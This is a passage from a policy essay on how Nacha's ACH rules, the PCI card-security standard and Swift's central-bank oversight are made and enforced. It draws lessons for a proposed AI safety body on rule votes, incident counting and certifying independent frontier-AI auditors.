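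An employer that pays wages by direct deposit sends a credit, which pushes money into the worker's account. A gym that collects a monthly fee sends a debit, which pulls money out of the customer's account. Nacha calls the employer and the gym "originators", and each sends its payments through its own bank, the originating bank. The worker's or customer's bank is the receiving bank. Debits are risky because the company that gets the money also starts the payment. The originating bank therefore guarantees that the customer authorized each debit, and the receiving bank can return a debit if the customer denies authorizing it.

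### Three years to a fraud rule

For a long time Nacha concentrated on debits that customers had not authorized. By September 2022, when it published a new plan for managing risk, it thought the bigger threat was criminals tricking people and companies into sending money themselves, for example by posing as a supplier with a new bank account. Nacha (2026) described this shift when the resulting rules took effect.

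Anyone can suggest a rule to Nacha. A committee of banks, credit unions and companies that use the network decides whether to develop the idea. The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the two operators have non-voting representatives on the committee. According to Nacha's *How the ACH Rules Are Made*, technical experts then check that the rule is workable, the public comments on a draft, and the committee revises it before sending it to Nacha's members for a vote.

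On May 2, 2023, Nacha published nine proposals on fraud and other risks in *ACH Risk Management 2023* (2023) and gave the public about six weeks to comment. One of them, in Nacha's *ACH Risk Management Proposals 2023* (2023), would have required every receiving bank to run a "commercially reasonable fraud detection system" from September 2024. The American Bankers Association replied that this needed more work, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA suggests changes to Nacha proposals on credit, debt risk management* (2023). The Clearing House supported most of the package.

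Members approved nine changes on March 15, 2024, according to a supplement to Nacha's rulebook (Nacha, 2024). The final version requires "risk-based processes and procedures" suited to each company's role in the payment. *Nacha Risk Management Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, explains that a bank does not have to screen every payment individually, but must assess the risks and put more effort into the larger ones.

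The monitoring duty began on March 20, 2026 for all originating banks and for the busiest of the other participants. This first phase covered about 175 receiving banks, which took in roughly 70 percent of the network's volume, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*. The duty extended to everyone else on June 19, a little over three years after Nacha had asked for comments. Ten months of that time passed before the vote, and the remaining 27 were for preparation.

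Nacha can move faster when a change costs its members almost nothing. In May 2026 it proposed letting a Treasury bureau use its directory of bank contacts. By July 27 the members had approved the change and it was in force (Nacha, 2026).

### Who can block a rule

Nacha's 48 voting members in 2012 were 31 financial institutions, most of them large, and 17 regional associations that represented banks and credit unions of all sizes. According to American Banker's *How Big Banks Killed a Plan to Speed Up Money Transfers*, a rule could pass if 75 percent of the members voted for it or if it won two-thirds of a weighted vote. A bank's weight depended on its payment volume and an association's on how many institutions it represented, but Nacha did not disclose the formula. A proposal that met either threshold still failed if two-thirds of the financial institutions or two-thirds of the associations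 voted against it.

A rule needed votes from 36 of the 48 members to pass by headcount, so 13 opponents could block it. Opponents with more than a third of the weight could also block it in the weighted vote, a share far easier for large banks to reach than for small ones. Small banks had some protection too, since 12 associations could block a rule that every large bank wanted. Visa had required a larger majority, 80 percent of its board, but only to change its bylaws, while Nacha's threshold applied to everyday operating rules.

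In August 2012 the members voted on a plan to settle payments on the same day instead of the next day. A majority supported it, but not a large enough one to pass it under either method. Opponents objected to the cost and feared that faster payments would leave less time to catch fraud. Some large banks also earned fees from wire transfers, which a cheap same-day service might have replaced, and three of them were building their own faster payment system. Nacha kept the votes secret. Of the country's four largest banks, only Citigroup told American Banker how it had voted, saying it had opposed the plan.

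A revised plan passed in 2015 and began in September 2016, five years after Nacha first asked for comments. This time originating banks had to pay receiving banks a fee for each same-day payment. Opponents of the earlier plan had complained that only originating banks would profit, so the fee probably won some of them over. Higher fees for newcomers had similarly persuaded Visa's foreign banks to accept open membership.

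Jim Petkovits of Wespay, one of the payments associations, called the rules "democratic" in Nacha (2025) because the network's participants write them. The companies and consumers who make the payments can comment on proposed rules but can't vote in the final ballot, and the Federal Reserve's governors raised concerns about this during the debate over same-day payments. Jan Estep, Nacha's president at the time, replied to such complaints that banks should decide because they have to guarantee the money. Her argument supports giving banks a vote but offers little reason to keep how they vote secret.

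### Why the rules bind banks that never voted

About 10,000 American banks and credit unions use the network, and very few of them vote directly. The rules bind the rest by contract. A bank accepts them to exchange payments with other banks, and requires its business customers to accept them too. The operators also write the rules into their own terms. The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhancements to Federal Reserve Bank Same-Day ACH Service* (2015) describes how the Reserve Banks adopted Nacha's amended rules for same-day payments by incorporating them into Operating Circular 4, the terms that govern FedACH.

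Federal agencies follow Nacha's rules for payments such as benefits and tax refunds under a Treasury regulation. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Federal Government Participation in the Automated Clearing House* (2024) explains that the regulation incorporates the rules "with some exceptions". The Treasury can therefore use a private rulebook without letting Nacha's members decide everything about government payments.

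The Federal Reserve has considerable power over Nacha because it runs one of the two operators. Nacha's 2015 ballot on same-day payments included a clause that would automatically suspend the new rule if the Federal Reserve did not support it by September 23. ABA Banking Journal (2015) called this a "de facto pocket veto", since the rule could not work if the Federal Reserve refused to process the payments. The Federal Reserve could stop the rule by declining to change its service, without needing a statutory power like the SEC's power to reject FINRA's rules.

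### From a complaint to a fine

Every bank on the network must audit its own compliance with the rules by December 31 each year. A missed audit is easy to prove, and an episode of the podcast Wrestling Payments describes a $5,000 fine for one.

Other cases usually begin when one bank reports another. Suppose a receiving bank returns a payment because the account has closed, but the originator sends more payments to the same account two and four weeks later. The receiving bank can report the originating bank to Nacha, whose staff first try to get the two banks to settle the matter. Nacha can also start a case itself.

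The accused bank normally gets a warning for a first violation. It has ten banking days to dispute the charge or promise a correction by a specific date. Cone (2026), in *Nacha Fines Explained*, sets out what can follow:

| Stage | What leads to it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A first violation, unless it is egregious | None |
| Class 1 | The same violation within a year of the promised correction | $1,000, then $2,500, then $5,000 for further repeats |
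| Class 2 | Serious failures, such as ignoring a notice or not carrying out a plan to reduce returns | $100,000 a month until the bank fixes the problem |
| Class 3 | A Class 2 violation that lasts three months, or an egregious violation | $500,000 a month, and possible suspension of the originator |

An egregious violation is wilful or reckless and involves either at least 500 payments or several payments totalling at least $500,000. It does not get a warning first. First Horizon's *2021 NACHA Rules Changes* adds that the enforcement panel can place such a violation in Class 2 or Class 3, and that Nacha can report Class 3 violations to the operators and government regulators.

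Nacha's staff present the evidence and recommend fines, but the panel decides. According to Nacha's *Volunteer Opportunities*, the panel has seven members, one each from a Federal Reserve Bank, the private operator, a large bank, a medium bank, a small bank, a credit union and a payments association. At least five must take part in a decision, and each has an alternate who steps in if the member has a conflict of interest. Separate arbitrators handle banks' claims for damages against each other.

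### Crossing the 0.5 percent threshold

Nacha limits the debits that receiving banks return as unauthorized to 0.5 percent of each originator's total debits over the preceding 60 days or two calendar months. Nacha (2025) gives the example of a company that sends 60,000 debits in April and 40,000 in May. If banks return 300 of the April debits and 200 of the May debits as unauthorized, the rate is 500 divided by 100,000, or 0.5 percent.

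Now suppose the company is a chain of gyms and the May figure is 260 instead of 200. The total is 560 and the rate is 0.56 percent. When Nacha asks about the rate, the chain's bank has ten banking days to dispute the figure or explain it. The bank also has to describe the chain's business, show how customers authorize their payments, provide proof of its own latest audit and send a plan to bring the rate below 0.5 percent within 30 days of the request.

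That can require a sharp improvement, because the bad month still counts. If the request arrives at the start of June and Nacha measures May and June together, a chain that sends 50,000 debits in June can have at most 189 unauthorized returns that month, a rate of less than 0.38 percent. The chain then has to stay below 0.5 percent for another 180 days. If it fails, or the bank leaves out part of its reply, a Class 2 case begins. Nacha fines the bank, not the gyms, so the bank has good reason either to press the chain to improve or to stop handling its payments.

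The bank can choose how to bring the rate down. Jeffcoat (2026), in *Is There an Industry Standard for Reviewing Unauthorized Return Rates?*, calls the obligation "outcome-based, not method-based".

Nacha treats other returns less strictly. It can open an inquiry if more than 3 percent of an originator's debits come back for administrative reasons, such as a closed account or a wrong account number, or if more than 15 percent come back for any reason. On the gym chain's 100,000 debits, these levels would be 3,000 and 15,000 returns. Exceeding them does not break a rule, but the panel can let Nacha's staff order the bank to reduce the rate. Failing to carry out a reduction plan is a rule violation. Nacha's *ACH Return Rates and the Case for Transparency* (2019) gives a sensible reason for the difference. A company can prevent unauthorized returns by getting proper permission for every debit,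 whereas other returns have many causes.

Most companies stay below the 0.5 percent threshold. Nacha lowered it from 1 percent in September 2015, but the new threshold was still more than 16 times the network's 2013 average of 0.03 percent, according to the Atlanta Fed's *New ACH Return Rate Threshold on the Horizon* (2014).

### Have the penalties changed conduct?

The following totals come from Nacha's *2019 National System of Fines Snapshot* (2021) and its compliance snapshots for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The averages are calculated by simple division.

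| Year | Violations reported | Panel cases | Fines | Total fines | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,049 | 173 | 172 | $488,500 | $2,840 |
| 2023 | 549 | 172 | 172 | $186,250 | $1,083 |
| 2024 | 794 | 131 | 145 | $361,250 | $2,491 |
| 2025 | 700 | 224 | 242 | $750,750 | $3,102 |

The panel rarely comes close to its maximum penalties. Its fines in 2025 totaled less than the maximum fine for two months of a single Class 3 violation. Small institutions received 174 of the 242 fines that year, but most American banks and credit unions are small, so this doesn't show that the panel is harder on them.

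There is little evidence on whether the fines deter anyone. Reported violations fell by a third between 2019 and 2025, but a violation is reported only if another bank bothers to file a report, and the panel's caseload rose. There is better evidence on what happens before a fine. Nacha processed almost 1,400 cases in the 18 months to June 2020, and only 257 went to the panel (Nacha 2020). Lorie Nash, who ran compliance, said Nacha's involvement was usually enough to make a bank fix the problem. But many of these problems were honest mistakes, such as a mistyped account number, and some banks would presumably have corrected them anyway.

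The return rates are also inconclusive. Unauthorized debits fell from about 0.07 percent of volume in the mid-2000s to 0.03 percent in 2013. The 0.5 percent threshold came later, so it cannot explain the fall. The older 1 percent threshold might have helped, but so might better software or growth in payments that customers seldom dispute. Nacha could learn more by comparing originators that were just above 0.5 percent in 2015 with those just below it.

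In the mid-2000s Nacha also proposed that originating banks pay receiving banks about $17 for every unauthorized debit, to cover the cost of handling it. The proposal won 57 percent of the vote but needed 67, according to Digital Transactions' *Members Reject NACHA’s Return-Fee Proposal, But NACHA Still Backs Idea*. Nacha later included a smaller fee in its rules, and its *Risk and Quality Rules Fact Sheet* (2019) put the justified range at $3.50 to $5.50. At $4.50 each, the gym chain's 560 returns would cost its bank $2,520, which is close to an average fine, and no one would need to file a complaint or hold a hearing.

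### Ballots and penalties for an AI body

SAFA could not wait three years for each rule, because developers replace their best models within months. It might not have to, since Nacha spent most of that time preparing thousands of banks and their customers, and SAFA might have only a dozen members. The ten months before the vote would be harder to shorten, because members want to know what a rule will cost them. SAFA could hold ballots on lasting duties, such as testing every model before release, and let its technical staff update the tests. Nacha's fraud rule works a little like this. It names no particular technology, so members do not have to vote again whenever criminals change their methods.

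SAFA's rules would be easier to block because it would have few members. If it had 12 members and required 75 percent approval, four developers could defeat a safety rule. It should at least publish each member's vote, so that customers and governments could ask those four for their reasons.

Nacha's practice of warning first suits violations that do little harm and tend to recur. A warning would be a poor response to the release of a dangerous model, which nobody may be able to undo, so SAFA would need a direct route to serious penalties, like the one Nacha has for egregious violations. Breaches would be easiest to punish if a panel could establish them from dates and records, such as a missed audit, a late incident report, or a release before the required tests had finished. Whether a developer's safeguards were good enough is a matter of judgment, and a developer facing a large penalty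 would contest it. Nacha has the same difficulty with its new fraud rule. The National Consumer Law Center (2023) had urged Nacha to also set a numerical limit on how often consumers ask for their money back from accounts at a given bank.

SAFA would also have to decide who counts incidents. An originating bank cannot improve its return rate by failing to look for bad payments, because the receiving banks record the returns and, since they bear the cost of bad payments, have a reason to complain. AI developers seldom know what happens inside each other's companies. If SAFA penalized them for the number of incidents they reported themselves, the developer that searched least carefully would have the best record. SAFA would need reports from customers, employees and outside assessors for the counts to be reliable enough to use in enforcement.

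## Card data security: one standard, separate enforcers

Card networks use outside assessors to check whether merchants protect card numbers. The assessors apply the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which dates from December 2004. Unlike Nacha, which writes its own rules and fines the banks that break them, the council that maintains PCI DSS cannot impose fines. Each card network sets its own penalties and collects them through the banks.

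### Five brands and one standard

The card brands once ran separate security programmes, although a thief who broke into a shop's computers could often take every brand's card numbers at once. On September 7, 2006, American Express, Discover, MasterCard, Visa and the Japanese brand JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain a common standard. The council's announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), promised that shared technical requirements and audit procedures would make compliance cheaper and quicker.

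Each of the five founding brands got one seat, according to American Banker's *New PCI standard council to add clarity, industry input*, and they own and govern the PCI council equally. Merchants, banks and equipment makers can comment on drafts and elect a board of advisors. The council also certifies assessors, and all five brands accept its list, so a merchant can hire one assessor instead of five.

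Each brand kept control of its own enforcement, which probably made the agreement easier to reach. The five competitors could agree on a list of safeguards without also having to set a common scale of fines or decide how hard to press a large merchant that one of them was anxious to keep.

Their first revision of the standard, released the same day, allowed a merchant to replace a required safeguard with another that gave similar protection. For example, a shop that didn't encrypt its card data could keep the data on a separate part of its network and tightly restrict access. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told American Banker that everyone had already been doing this informally. The revision also recommended scanning individual applications for weaknesses, which would become compulsory almost 22 months later.

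### From the brand to the shop

Visa's rules bind acquirers by contract, and each acquirer writes them into its own contracts with merchants. Visa itself has no contract with the merchants. Chief Justice Sudderth, in *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc.*, describes how this arrangement worked for a chain of beauty-supply stores whose acquirer was Fifth Third Bank.

Merchants above a certain volume of Visa sales need an evaluation every year. An assessor runs more than 300 tests on more than 200 requirements, then condenses the results into a three-page summary with a checkbox for each of 12 broad categories. The assessor and the merchant both sign the summary, which goes with the full report to the acquirer and eventually to Visa. A merchant's internal audit department can also do the evaluation.

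If hackers break into a merchant's systems, Visa can make the merchant hire a forensic investigator. Visa may charge the acquirer if the merchant was violating the standard at the time, the violation could have helped the hackers, and the damage was large enough. The charge covers counterfeit fraud above the normal level on the exposed accounts and pays issuers a fixed sum per account, from about $2.50 to $7, for costs such as replacing cards.

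Suppose hackers expose 100,000 eligible accounts, counterfeit fraud on them runs $800,000 above normal, and the fixed sum is $5 per account. These figures are invented. The acquirer owes $800,000 for the fraud plus $500,000 in fixed sums, or $1.3 million, unless a cap reduces it. It can appeal to Visa within 30 days. Visa passes on what it collects to the issuers, and the acquirer usually recovers the money from the merchant if their contract allows it.

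The acquirer is the weak point. It is supposed to supervise the merchant, but it also earns money from the merchant's sales and could lose the account to a less demanding bank. The acquirer may be charged after a breach, but that threat gives it less reason to be strict if it expects to pass the charge on to the merchant.

### How many companies comply

Compliance with the whole standard is low and has been falling. According to Verizon, 43.4 percent of organizations complied fully in 2020, 32.4 percent in 2022 and 14.3 percent in 2023. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, attribute the 2023 drop to companies preparing for a new version of the standard. The paper does not give the size of Verizon's sample or explain how it was chosen. Verizon also sells assessments, so its figures may not represent merchants in general.

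Full compliance is hard when a standard has more than 200 requirements. A company with a 99.5 percent chance of meeting each of 200 requirements, independently of the others, would meet them all only 37 percent of the time. The rate of full compliance can therefore be low even if most companies meet most of the requirements, though hackers may need only one gap.

In December 2025 Park and Hastings compared PCI DSS with HIPAA, which protects health data in the United States, and with the European Union's GDPR, which covers personal data, and NIS2, which covers cybersecurity. They also calculated the largest penalty for a company the size of Meta, with annual revenue of $134.9 billion.

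| Rules | What the rate measures | Rate | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Organizations in full compliance in 2022 | 32% | $1.2 million a year |
| HIPAA | An estimate from 22 penalty cases in 2022 | 92% | $8.4 million |
| GDPR | An estimate from 493 penalty cases in 2022 | 87% | $5.4 billion |
| NIS2 | EU countries expected to have put it into national law by the end of 2025 | 70% | $2.7 billion |

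Park and Hastings conclude that stronger enforcement goes with higher compliance, but the four rates measure different things. For HIPAA they divided the number of penalty cases by the number of organizations, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted that from one. If an agency never punished anyone, this formula would give a compliance rate of 100 percent. The multiplier is also arbitrary. If they had used 100,000, HIPAA's rate would have been between 12 and 27 percent, below that of PCI DSS.

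The penalties are also hard to compare. The PCI DSS figure comes from industry reports of fines of up to $100,000 a month and excludes what merchants pay after a breach. Sally Beauty's charge for a single breach was $14.29 million, about 12 times the $1.2 million annual maximum those reports imply.

Their argument about acquirers does not depend on these numbers. They recommend that an independent authority monitor merchants, because a bank is reluctant to punish its own customers. The authority would also publish which merchants comply. They think higher fines might lead some merchants to stop taking cards. Al Pascual, a fraud analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research, likewise blamed the "lack of an effective mechanism to ensure compliance" in comments to Digital Transactions.

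### Assessors and their clients

A merchant that uses an outside assessor chooses and pays that assessor. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor, and the banks that would suffer from a breach have no say in which assessor the merchant chooses.

Hackers broke into Sally Beauty's systems twice in just over a year. In October 2014, between the two breaches, the company had an assessment and signed a statement that it complied with the standard. After the second breach, in 2015, an investigator found that it was not complying and that this had let the hackers in. Visa accused Sally Beauty of fraud over the signed statement. The assessor may have missed the problem, or the company may have let its security lapse afterwards. The investigator had an easier job than the assessor because the breach had already shown that there was a weakness to find.

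Target, the American retailer, said it had passed its card data security assessment in September 2013. About two months later, hackers began taking card numbers from its stores. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm, over the breach. One of the banks, Trustmark National Bank, soon withdrew after Trustwave denied some of the allegations, according to *Bank drops lawsuit against Target and Trustwave* (2014).

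Target also had to negotiate with each network separately, and the settlement terms differed even though the networks shared a security standard. MasterCard agreed on $19 million for its issuers, but the deal required acceptance by the issuers of at least 90 percent of the affected cards and collapsed in May 2015. Visa's agreement, worth up to $67 million, needed no such approval (McGinty, 2015, *Target to Settle Data Breach Claims of Visa Card Issuers*).

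In March 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine assessment firms to describe how they worked. They included PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant, SecurityMetrics and Verizon's business division (FTC, 2016). The agency asked for sample assessments and details of how assessors dealt with clients and what other services they sold, including breach investigations. It also asked what percentage of clients each firm had found compliant and how much the firm earned from assessments, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC announces study of PCI DSS assessment companies*. The orders also covered policies on conflicts of interest (Veltsos, 2016).

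The orders were for a study and did not accuse the firms of wrongdoing, but the agency asked for the right numbers. A firm that passes nearly every client might have unusually careful clients or lenient assessors. Comparing its pass rate with its clients' later breaches would help show which explanation is correct.

### Two merchants challenge the charges

Cisero's, a small restaurant in Utah, was one of the first merchants to fight the penalties in court. In March 2008 Visa told U.S. Bank, the restaurant's acquirer, that fraud had occurred elsewhere on cards used at Cisero's. The networks decided that the restaurant had exposed more than 8,000 accounts and broken the standard by storing unencrypted card data, according to American Banker's *Merchant Sues Processor and Bank After Alleged Breach*.

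*Rare Legal Fight Takes On Credit Card Company Security Standards and Fines* (Walton, 2012) lists the charges. Visa put the restaurant's total liability at $1.33 million but charged $55,000, and the owners said it explained neither figure. MasterCard charged $15,000, plus $13,849 for two issuers' losses. These charges total $83,849, though Walton gives a total of about $90,000. U.S. Bank took about $10,000 from the restaurant's account and sued for the rest in 2010.

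The owners had hired two forensic firms, and neither found concrete evidence of a breach. One was Cybertrust, part of the Verizon business that later received an FTC order. In a countersuit, the owners argued that they had no real choice about the contract, which they signed before PCI DSS existed and at a time when merchants could not read Visa's rules. They also said that U.S. Bank and its affiliate Elavon had accepted the fines without letting them respond. In September 2012 a Utah judge let them set out more precisely what duties the bank owed them, according to The Green Sheet's *Cisero's amends counterclaim in Elavon case* (2012). The ruling covered only what they could plead, and the case was still going two months later.

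Genesco, a shoe and clothing retailer, could afford a longer legal fight. It disclosed a break-in in December 2010, and Visa charged Genesco's two acquiring banks $13,298,900.16 in fines and reimbursements to issuers. Out-Law News (2013) reported that the banks took the money from Genesco under their contracts. Genesco sued Visa in March 2013 to recover it.

Genesco argued that Visa had ignored its own rules. It said the hackers could not have taken card numbers from Genesco's servers, because the servers restarted regularly and overwrote the files that might have held them. According to Digital Transactions, the complaint said Visa had not shown that at least 10,000 accounts were compromised, that a violation of the standard had led to the theft, or that fraud on the accounts was higher than normal. Genesco also argued that the charge was a penalty, which California law does not allow in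 a contract. In July 2013, the judge refused to dismiss Genesco's claim of unfair business practices, according to Law360's *Genesco Inc. v. Visa, Inc. et al*.

The two companies settled in May 2016, and Genesco reported a gain of $8.9 million, about two-thirds of what Visa had collected. The size of the recovery suggests that Visa saw some risk in a trial, but the settlement left the main legal question open.

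Later rulings mostly favoured the networks. In December 2021 an appeals court reversed a Texas trial court's ruling that Visa's charge to Sally Beauty was an unlawful penalty. Applying California law, the appeals court presumed that the formula was a valid estimate of damages and found that none of Sally Beauty's objections overcame that presumption. It also let Visa pursue its fraud claim. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the restaurant company Landry's had to repay its acquirer for more than $20 million in charges from Visa and MasterCard, according to Justia's *Paymentech v. Landry's* (2023).

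A merchant with a better contract could still win. Spec's, a Texas liquor store chain, also broke the standard before hackers took its customers' card data. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless upheld a multimillion-dollar judgment in the chain's favour because of the wording of its agreement, as Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* explains. One badly drafted contract can stop a penalty that has to pass through several.

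Banks argue that without the charges, issuers would pay for other companies' carelessness. The American Bankers Association's *Visa vs Sally Beauty Supply* notes that merchants suffer card data breaches more than six times as often as financial institutions. But there are far more merchants than banks, so this does not show that the average merchant is more careless. The Retail Litigation Center's *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc* calls the programme "double dipping", presumably because interchange fees already help issuers cover fraud losses.

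Cisero's complaint about procedure seems stronger than either side's argument about money. Visa's rules give the acquirer the right to appeal, but the acquirer has little reason to use it if the merchant will pay anyway. The company that bears a penalty should be able to see the evidence and contest it directly.

### Moving losses to whoever lacked a chip

American card networks handled chip cards differently. A thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit, but copying a chip is much harder. Until October 2015, the issuer generally bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop. After that, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip. If both had adopted it, or neither had, the issuer still paid.

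Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a chip card and spends $400 in a shop. Before the change, the issuer lost the $400. Afterwards, if the shop's terminal could read only stripes, the acquirer lost the money and usually recovered it from the shop. If the shop had a chip terminal but the card had no chip, the issuer still lost the money. Both sides therefore had a reason to upgrade, and the more fraud they faced, the stronger it was.

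Applying this rule did not require an assessor, because the records of a sale show whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. As a further incentive, Visa exempted acquirers from some breach charges if their merchants had installed chip terminals.

Chip terminals became common in American shops over the next few years, and counterfeit fraud fell at the shops that had them. Some thieves moved online, where the chip gave no protection because they needed only a card's details. The liability shift had rewarded merchants only for installing chip terminals, so it did little about fraud that chips could not stop.

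Merchants also sued the four large networks over the policy, claiming that it had shifted billions of dollars in fraud losses onto them. In October 2025 Visa agreed to pay $119.7 million and MasterCard $79.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025). Earlier settlements from American Express and Discover brought the total to $231.7 million. Even a rule that is easy to apply can lead to years of litigation when competitors adopt it together and others bear the losses.

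### Who should certify AI auditors

A liability shift suits a safeguard that is clearly either in place or not, and few AI safeguards are like that. Judging whether a developer can keep a model from helping hackers, or would notice if somebody stole the model, takes experts with access to confidential information. SAFA's founders plan to certify such experts, as the card brands' council does for card data security.

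In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

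Auditors at the higher levels would need to interview staff and see how a developer trained a model, how it divided its computing power and what its managers decided. Card assessors use a much narrower checklist, and the results go to banks and networks. Brundage and colleagues want the developer's board to receive the full report of each audit and the public to receive a summary with sensitive details removed.

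Two developers moved towards this in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

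Redactions can still leave readers with little evidence to judge. When METR (2026) published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders then had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. SAFA could have a second auditor read the full version and say publicly whether the removed material supports the conclusion.

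Being paid by the companies they assess is a bigger problem for AI auditors than for card assessors, because there are so few developers. An auditor with four developers as clients might lose a quarter of its income by failing one of them, whereas losing one shop makes little difference to a card assessor. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardize their contracts so that developers could not shop around for leniency, and impose a waiting period before people moved between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits, but these restrictions would apply to those organizations too.

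SAFA could collect fees from its members and choose each developer's auditor itself. To avoid price fixing, its staff would have to take bids and negotiate prices without the members. A developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement.

A certificate should also expire when what it covers changes. Sally Beauty's statement of compliance was of little use a few months later, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and having auditors return after a new release or a serious incident. A different auditor should investigate an incident, because the original one would be judging its own work.

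The card brands certified assessors to inspect other companies. They had good reason to want strict inspections, since breaches at shops cost their banks money and damaged confidence in their cards. SAFA's founders, by contrast, would be certifying their own inspectors. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate nonprofit that would oversee auditors under standards the government approves and could revoke their accreditation. If no government is willing to approve standards, SAFA's independent directors should control certification and publish each auditor's record, including how many developers it passed and what later went wrong at those developers.

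## SWIFT: owned by banks, overseen by central banks

Swift, originally an acronym for the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries most of banks' international payment instructions. Banks own the company, and central banks oversee it. For 27 years the central banks had only persuasion, but in 2025 Belgium, where Swift has its headquarters, passed a law that lets its central bank give Swift orders and fine it.

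### Messages and votes

Suppose a Belgian company owes a Thai supplier $50,000. The company's bank sends a Swift message to a New York bank where it keeps a dollar account. If the supplier's bank also has an account there, the New York bank transfers $50,000 from the first account to the second and sends the supplier's bank a message. Swift carries both messages but never holds the money, so it doesn't need a settlement guarantee like MasterCard's. However, banks normally act on properly authenticated instructions, so a false message can cause a bank to transfer money.

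Swift began in 1973 as a cooperative of 239 banks in 15 countries. It now serves about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories, according to Vincent Versluys of the National Bank of Belgium in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025). Swift periodically reallocates its shares according to how much each member uses the network. Each paid share carries one vote, according to Swift's *General Meetings of Shareholders*.

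Board seats also depended on use, but measured by country. Until 2026 the board had up to 25 directors. The six countries whose members held the most shares could each propose two, the next ten could each propose one, and the rest could together propose three. Sixteen countries could therefore propose 22 of the 25 directors.

### La Poste's complaint

La Poste, the French post office, held accounts and made payments for millions of people in competition with French banks, but it was not legally a bank. Swift refused to admit it, and La Poste complained to the European Commission.

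In March 1997 the Commission formally accused Swift of abusing a dominant position. It regarded Swift as an essential facility, meaning something that competitors need and cannot reasonably build. No other network connected banks worldwide, so an institution without Swift could hardly offer international transfers. The Commission also objected that Swift had set unjustified admission criteria and applied them unequally.

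That October, Swift agreed to admit any institution that met the criteria for joining domestic payment systems set by the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank. The Commission suspended its case without a final decision, so no court ruled on whether Swift was essential. The argument that it was essential was stronger than Sears's argument against Visa, since Sears already had its own card network. Because the new criteria came from a public body, La Poste's competitors also no longer set the conditions for its admission.

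Swift's owners still vote on the eligibility criteria. According to Swift, a change needs 75 percent of the votes cast at a meeting that represents at least half of the shares. If exactly half take part, the owners of just over 12.5 percent of all shares can block it. The threshold protects applicants when members want to tighten the criteria and existing members when somebody wants to relax them.

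Open access can conflict with security. Awrey and colleagues argue that the designers of a payment network can generally control only two of three things: its stability, access to it and investment in it. Costly safety requirements, for example, can keep small institutions out. Swift faced this problem after 2016, when it had to get thousands of banks already on its network to improve their security.

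### What the overseers could not order

The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because Swift is a Belgian company. It works with the European Central Bank and the central banks of ten other countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain. One group of officials examines Swift's technology, a more senior group decides strategy, and a third takes the conclusions to Swift's board. A wider forum shares information with other central banks, and Swift lists the central banks of China and Russia among the forum's members.

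The overseers see board papers, security audits and incident reports, and make recommendations. Since 2007 they have organized this work around five expectations, which cover risk management, information security, reliability, planning for new technology and communication with users. They could not fine Swift, remove a director or order it to follow a recommendation. They also did not certify its systems, so Swift could not cite the central banks' approval in response to complaints about a failure.

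Persuasion probably worked better than this suggests, because central banks also supervise many of the banks that own Swift. But the overseers came to want a "legal backstop", as Nikolaï Boeckx, the National Bank's head of Swift oversight, called it in Financial Forum. They had last thoroughly reviewed the arrangement in 2005. Since then, regulators had given banks much stricter rules on cyberattacks, but these did not apply to Swift, which was neither a bank nor a payment system. Swift was also buying more standard technology and offering more services that competed with those of other companies.

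Members of the Belgian parliament drafted a bill on the oversight of financial messaging providers, with technical help from the overseers. In the explanatory memorandum to the bill, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Chamber of Representatives, 2024), they argued that voluntary oversight had already reached its limits elsewhere. The European Central Bank had made its expectations for the most important payment systems binding in 2014, and Belgium had done the same for large payment processors in 2017. The members cited no recommendation that Swift had refused to follow.

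The law is dated May 25, 2025. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), the version that a parliamentary committee approved in April, covers any Belgian provider that averages at least a billion financial messages a year over three years.

| | Oversight by persuasion | The 2025 committee text |
|---|---|---|
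| Information | What Swift agreed to provide | Whatever the National Bank requires, plus inspections |
| Changes to Swift's practices | Recommendations | Binding deadlines, then orders to reduce risks or sell part of the business |
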